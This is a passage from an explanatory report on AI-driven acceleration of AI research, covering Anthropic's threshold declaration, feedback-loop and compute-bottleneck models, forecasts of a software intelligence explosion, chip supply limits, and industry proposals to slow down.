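Claude also did most of the rating, so the result depends on how well a model can judge its own contribution. The share of projects is also a poor measure of their importance. Claude could lead a quarter of the research while people still made most of the important decisions, which would fit METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training on its own. Even so, an increase this large in seven months is unlikely to be only measurement error. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which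 Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. At the start of November, Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, based on METR's results.

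Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration is therefore mainly a forecast by people with access to the redacted data, and it adds no new measurement of how much AI has sped up research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

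There is much less evidence from the other leading companies. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold, which shows how heavily its staff rely on AI but doesn't measure how much faster its research has become. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining OpenAI, but they were testing the system that monitors its AI agents rather than the speed of its research.

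METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers is the closest equivalent to the Anthropic result, but it is based on benchmark scores and lacks the internal data needed to identify a cause. If Anthropic has moved ahead of a slower field, its pace is a poor guide to AI research in general. But if the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, the company's true acceleration may be closer to 1.4.

### Faster research and self-sustaining acceleration

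Test scores, interviews and code output all support the claim that AI has made research at Anthropic faster, and they have different weaknesses. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 and partly because AI's share of the credit may be anywhere from under half to most.

The data do not show that the speed keeps rising by itself. METR found that average growth was faster in the later of two periods, but growth may have stopped speeding up before that period ended. A loop below the threshold can produce the same result. If outside effort grows steadily, such a loop eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1 ÷ (1 − k × r). In Cotra's first step, doubling overall progress requires a 2.5- to 3-fold increase in the pace of software progress. A loop with k × r between 0.6 and 0.67 would produce that increase, and the pace would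 then level off.

Anthropic was also still hiring, and Kwa estimates that compute was growing about threefold a year. The measurements therefore cannot show what would happen if staff and hardware stayed fixed.

A stronger loop remains possible, since its effects may have only begun to appear. Cotra points out that AI's help must have kept growing just to sustain the new pace. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the same period, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Better evidence would be another clear rise in the pace of progress during 2027 at a company whose staff and research compute were growing no faster than before.

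## What could make AI research level off

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating over the next year. Progress could still level off over a longer period. AI might add less and less to research effort, lowering the loop strength (k), or improvements might become harder to find, lowering the returns to research (r). Either change could push k × r below 1 or keep it there.

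### Too little compute for experiments

If better models supplied unlimited research labour but the stock of hardware stayed fixed, the pace of research would depend on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company then uses 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

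The table shows the factor by which research effort grows as labour increases, assuming that labour and compute count equally in research and that compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort no matter how many AI workers a company runs. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, progress keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 1 divided by labour's weight, a threshold of 2 in this example. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1.

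Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of their model, labour and raw compute produce research. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a much larger factor, which gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute corresponds to a 380-fold rise in compute per employee.

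The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Suppose the largest training run also grows 380-fold while compute gets ten times cheaper. A full-scale experiment then costs 38 times as much relative to wages. If the company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, it has apparently found no way to do research with fewer. This version gives a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

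The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both could be wrong if it changed. The first estimate also drops to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated another way, and a value below 1 would make compute a bottleneck again.

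Researchers could need fewer large experiments if they learned to predict the results from small ones. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute is good enough, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many tests. That one-time gain would not remove the bottleneck, but if AI kept learning to make predictions from smaller and smaller tests, it might.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations behind two open language models and concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute needed to develop the more demanding innovations doubled every year. If that continued, a company with a fixed amount of hardware could develop fewer of them each year.

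AI researchers give mixed answers about how much compute limits their work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If σ and λ are both 1, this gives compute a weight of only 0.22, and r would have to exceed about 1.3. But one Anthropic researcher told METR in 2026 that only ideas and compute still held them back.

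Experiments could provide better evidence than past spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then comparing what they achieve. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of staff. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone added little but doubling both added a lot, labour and compute would be poor substitutes. Developers could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

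### Improvements that need larger training runs

Fixed hardware would also limit the size of training runs, and some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that pretraining became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a large 2023 model. (The total of nearly 7,000 given earlier comes from a previous version of the paper.) It breaks down roughly as

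352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed 3.7-fold, and everything that does not depend on scale contributed 2.6-fold. In very small training runs, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods that Gundlach's team did not test raises this to about 76-fold.

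An improvement that depends on scale can look like continuing invention. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If a developer kept this design for years while its training compute grew about fourfold a year, the model would stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. But its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year when measured against the design that preceded the transformer, because its advantage over that older design widens with scale. This apparent growth would stop if the developer's compute stopped growing.

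Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, capability rises until A reaches 10, then stays at 100 however good the algorithms become.

The factor of 352 is a large extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues may have tuned the older design less well than its best users could have. The study also stops in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

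Evidence from later models is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek therefore made up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, but its most useful innovations work best at large scale.

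Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a direct link between growth in compute and growth in METR's time horizon, so that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. But their model assumes there won't be a software intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence against one.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. But Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

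This is compatible with a strong dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a budget of 1.3 × 10²² calculations for 2023. A run of 10²⁶ is about 7,700 times larger, which is large enough for scale-dependent methods to work well. A company can also keep its final training runs at a similar size while using far more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did that, its progress is evidence that training runs don't have to keep growing, but not that experimental compute can stay fixed. The published limit covers most of the models, not all, and doesn't show whether training runs grew during the year.

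Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is more optimistic about progress without larger training runs. He thinks progress could keep speeding up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). His view is supported by Cunningham and colleagues' argument that researchers would look for different methods if their compute were fixed. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method's benefits may not show until someone tries it at large scale, so limited compute could make the best ideas harder to recognise.

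### Work that AI does badly

AI may speed up some parts of research and leave the others almost unchanged. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 1 to 0.55, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 0.505, a further gain of 9%. However much that step improves, overall efficiency can't quite double unless the other step also improves. A loop that started above the threshold could therefore drop below it within a few improvements.

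AI will probably help most where answers can be checked quickly. A developer can find out within minutes whether new code runs a model faster, but may need a long training run to learn whether a new design is better. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Even on easily checked tasks, an AI agent may run out of ideas quickly. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The volunteers' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to apple picking, in which an agent quickly takes the fruit within reach. Spending more on the same model would then add little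 to research effort, but a better model might find improvements that this one couldn't. The result comes from a single run published in July 2026, and it doesn't show how much further each new model gets.

Training data could also hold progress back. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from removing poor text from a training set, happen only once. But developers can produce more material for later stages of training, such as exercises with answers a computer can check, and AI can help write it.

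Data seems to matter less in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. Researchers could separate the effects of data and model design by training old designs on new data and new designs on old data.

### Narrow and broad progress

AI research could accelerate even if progress in most other AI abilities did not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful across the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI might keep getting better at programming, mathematics and other work whose answers can be checked quickly, while improving slowly at messier work.

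Evidence that AI has had broad economic effects is still limited. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey can't show whether the limited effects so far are because AI isn't capable enough or because firms have been slow to use it.

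Progress on narrow tasks can spread to many other kinds of work. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to score well on research benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning while in use. If progress does not spread, AI companies will also find it harder to earn enough to buy more chips.

### Low ceilings and a distant limit

Some components of an AI system have little room to improve. For example, if a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, even a perfect replacement can only double its speed. AI is good at optimising kernels, so it could produce rapid gains for a while and then reach this limit.

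The limit for AI software as a whole may be much further away. Forethought starts from a rough estimate that a person's brain performs 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. It guesses that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸, so training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Given the uncertainty, Forethought puts the gap between 100-fold and a million-fold.

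Learning can probably be more efficient than it is in humans. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but receives perhaps 10⁹ pieces of information in 30 years, far less than developers would give an artificial network of that size. People also spend most of their time learning things unrelated to their work. Forethought estimates that these and other differences leave room for a further 10⁴- to 10¹⁰-fold gain in efficiency, for a total of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.

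These figures are largely guesswork and span a very wide range. For comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell only about 100-fold in three years. Forethought also mentions two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last beyond one tenfold gain.

### When a research approach runs out

Acceleration can begin and then end well before AI reaches any final limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

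reproduction number = (strength of feedback × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

"Strength of feedback" is how much a better AI could raise research productivity. The "share that gets through" is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. If the product of the two is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, while if it is below 1, the effect fades.

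In Burtsev's main example, the share that gets through starts at half and rises as AI improves. Research also gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach. The next table shows the reproduction number at four points on the way to that limit. The halfway point represents AI with broad human-level ability, and the point 80% of the way there represents superintelligence.

| Strength of feedback | At the start | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Years from 50% to 80% |
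|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.28 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 0.45 |

With a feedback strength of 3, improvements amplify one another only between about 11% and 30% of the way. Even so, AI reaches the halfway point in 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. At a strength of 15, acceleration continues until about 87% of the way, after AI has passed both milestones. Burtsev chose the numbers to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts.

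A new approach can restart the process by raising the limit. Suppose AI is halfway to the limit in the third row, where the reproduction number is 0.75, and a discovery doubles that limit. The remaining distance triples, and the reproduction number rises to 2.2. Something similar happened in genome sequencing when parallel machines replaced capillary machines, but sequencing had almost no tool loop to amplify the gain.

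Burtsev's model also implies a limit on how fast an acceleration can develop. If the reproduction number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next AI model, the extra progress can double at most every six months, however much research a company does. To go faster, the company has to shorten its development cycle.

Companies can also speed one another up. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, its total is 1.1. Progress could then accelerate across the industry even though neither company could sustain it alone. Measurements inside one company would not show this.

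### How large an acceleration could be

Forethought estimated how much progress a software intelligence explosion would bring before it ended. The estimate starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI workers that think 30 times as fast. It holds compute fixed and assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal reviews. Software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. After that, the pace would depend mainly on r and the distance to the software limit.

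Forethought's central value for r is 1.2. It starts from a measured value for image recognition and makes a series of adjustments.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make each AI worker more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
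| Ideas get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The second step doubles r, but the evidence for it is mixed. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With a factor of 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, r ends at about 1.0, the threshold. Forethought's full range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

With these inputs, the simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, to which software and compute each contributed about half. Since compute is fixed in the simulations, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

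A jump of three years could happen even if r is somewhat below 1, because progress would start out fast. At Forethought's median values, progress speeds up at first, then starts to slow once training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

The main calculation probably overstates the jump from full automation, because weaker AI will already have found many of the easier improvements. But a version with gradual automation gives broadly similar results. The forecast also depends on whether companies reach full automation. In a separate 2025 forecasting exercise, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%.

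### Turning revenue into chips

AI companies can escape a limit on compute by spending their revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this funding loop to their condition for acceleration. With their earlier estimate of 0.56 for k × r, an r of 1, and compute making up half of research effort, the condition becomes roughly

0.56 + m + 0.5 × m > 1

where m is the percentage rise in a company's budget caused by a 1% gain in effective compute. The first m represents larger training runs, and the second represents additional experiments. The threshold is then an m of about 0.3. If k × r is really only 0.3, the threshold for m rises to about 0.5.

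Revenue has grown about threefold a year and effective compute about tenfold, which gives an m of ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 0.48. On these figures, the financial loop could be strong enough. But revenue also grows because more people hear about AI and companies hire sales staff, and budgets depend partly on what investors expect. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that companies can keep turning money into chips without driving up chip prices.

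Chip production may not keep up with AI's demand for compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* guessed in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of the industry's manufacturing capacity. At that level, AI's share could double fewer than three times before chipmakers would need new factories. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the computing power from each silicon wafer grows 40% a year, AI would use all of the 2025 capacity by about mid-2028. New factories would raise that limit, but they take years to build.

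Companies can partly make up for a shortage of chips by getting more work from each one. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, according to Epoch AI, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. This efficiency gain increases the supply of AI labour more than the supply of experiments.

Chips need memory, networking equipment, cooling and electricity to run, and whichever of these is scarcest limits how fast a company can add compute. Burtsev gives an example in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. A company that reached human-level AI with twice the compute it needed would have to increase its compute 50-fold to reach superintelligence. That would take about four years if its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, but 16 years at the 28% a year Burtsev assumes.

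Spending can't outgrow the economy for long either. If AI investment made up 1% of a country's output and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole economy in a little over four years. Growth in investment would have to slow before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* predicts that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute does.

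### Decisions to slow down

Public opposition can restrict computing power before chips or money run out. According to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local protests. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

AI companies are also discussing limits of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models kept getting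 better at research.
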